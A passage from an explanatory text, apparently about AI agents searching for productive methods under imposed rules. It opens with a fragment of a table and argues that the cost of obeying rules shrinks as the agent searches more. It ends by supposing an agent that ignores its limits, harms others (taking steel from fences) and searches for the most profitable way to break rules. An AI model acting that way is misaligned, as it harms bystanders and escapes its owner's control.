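| 50 | 10 | 98 | 91 | 7 |
| 500 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 0.8 |

Obeying the rules reduces the agent's output by about 40% after five searches but by less than 1% after 500, so by then the owner has almost nothing to gain by lifting the rules. A creative agent might also find better ways to do acceptable things, such as a guard for the bending machine that doesn't slow it down.

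The calculation assumes that acceptable methods are as productive as the others on average. If the most productive methods are productive because they harm someone, as when the agent takes its steel from other people's fences, more searching won't find acceptable methods that match them. The calculation also assumes that the agent obeys the limits. If it ignores them, the same 500 searches would make it more likely to find the most profitable way to break them.
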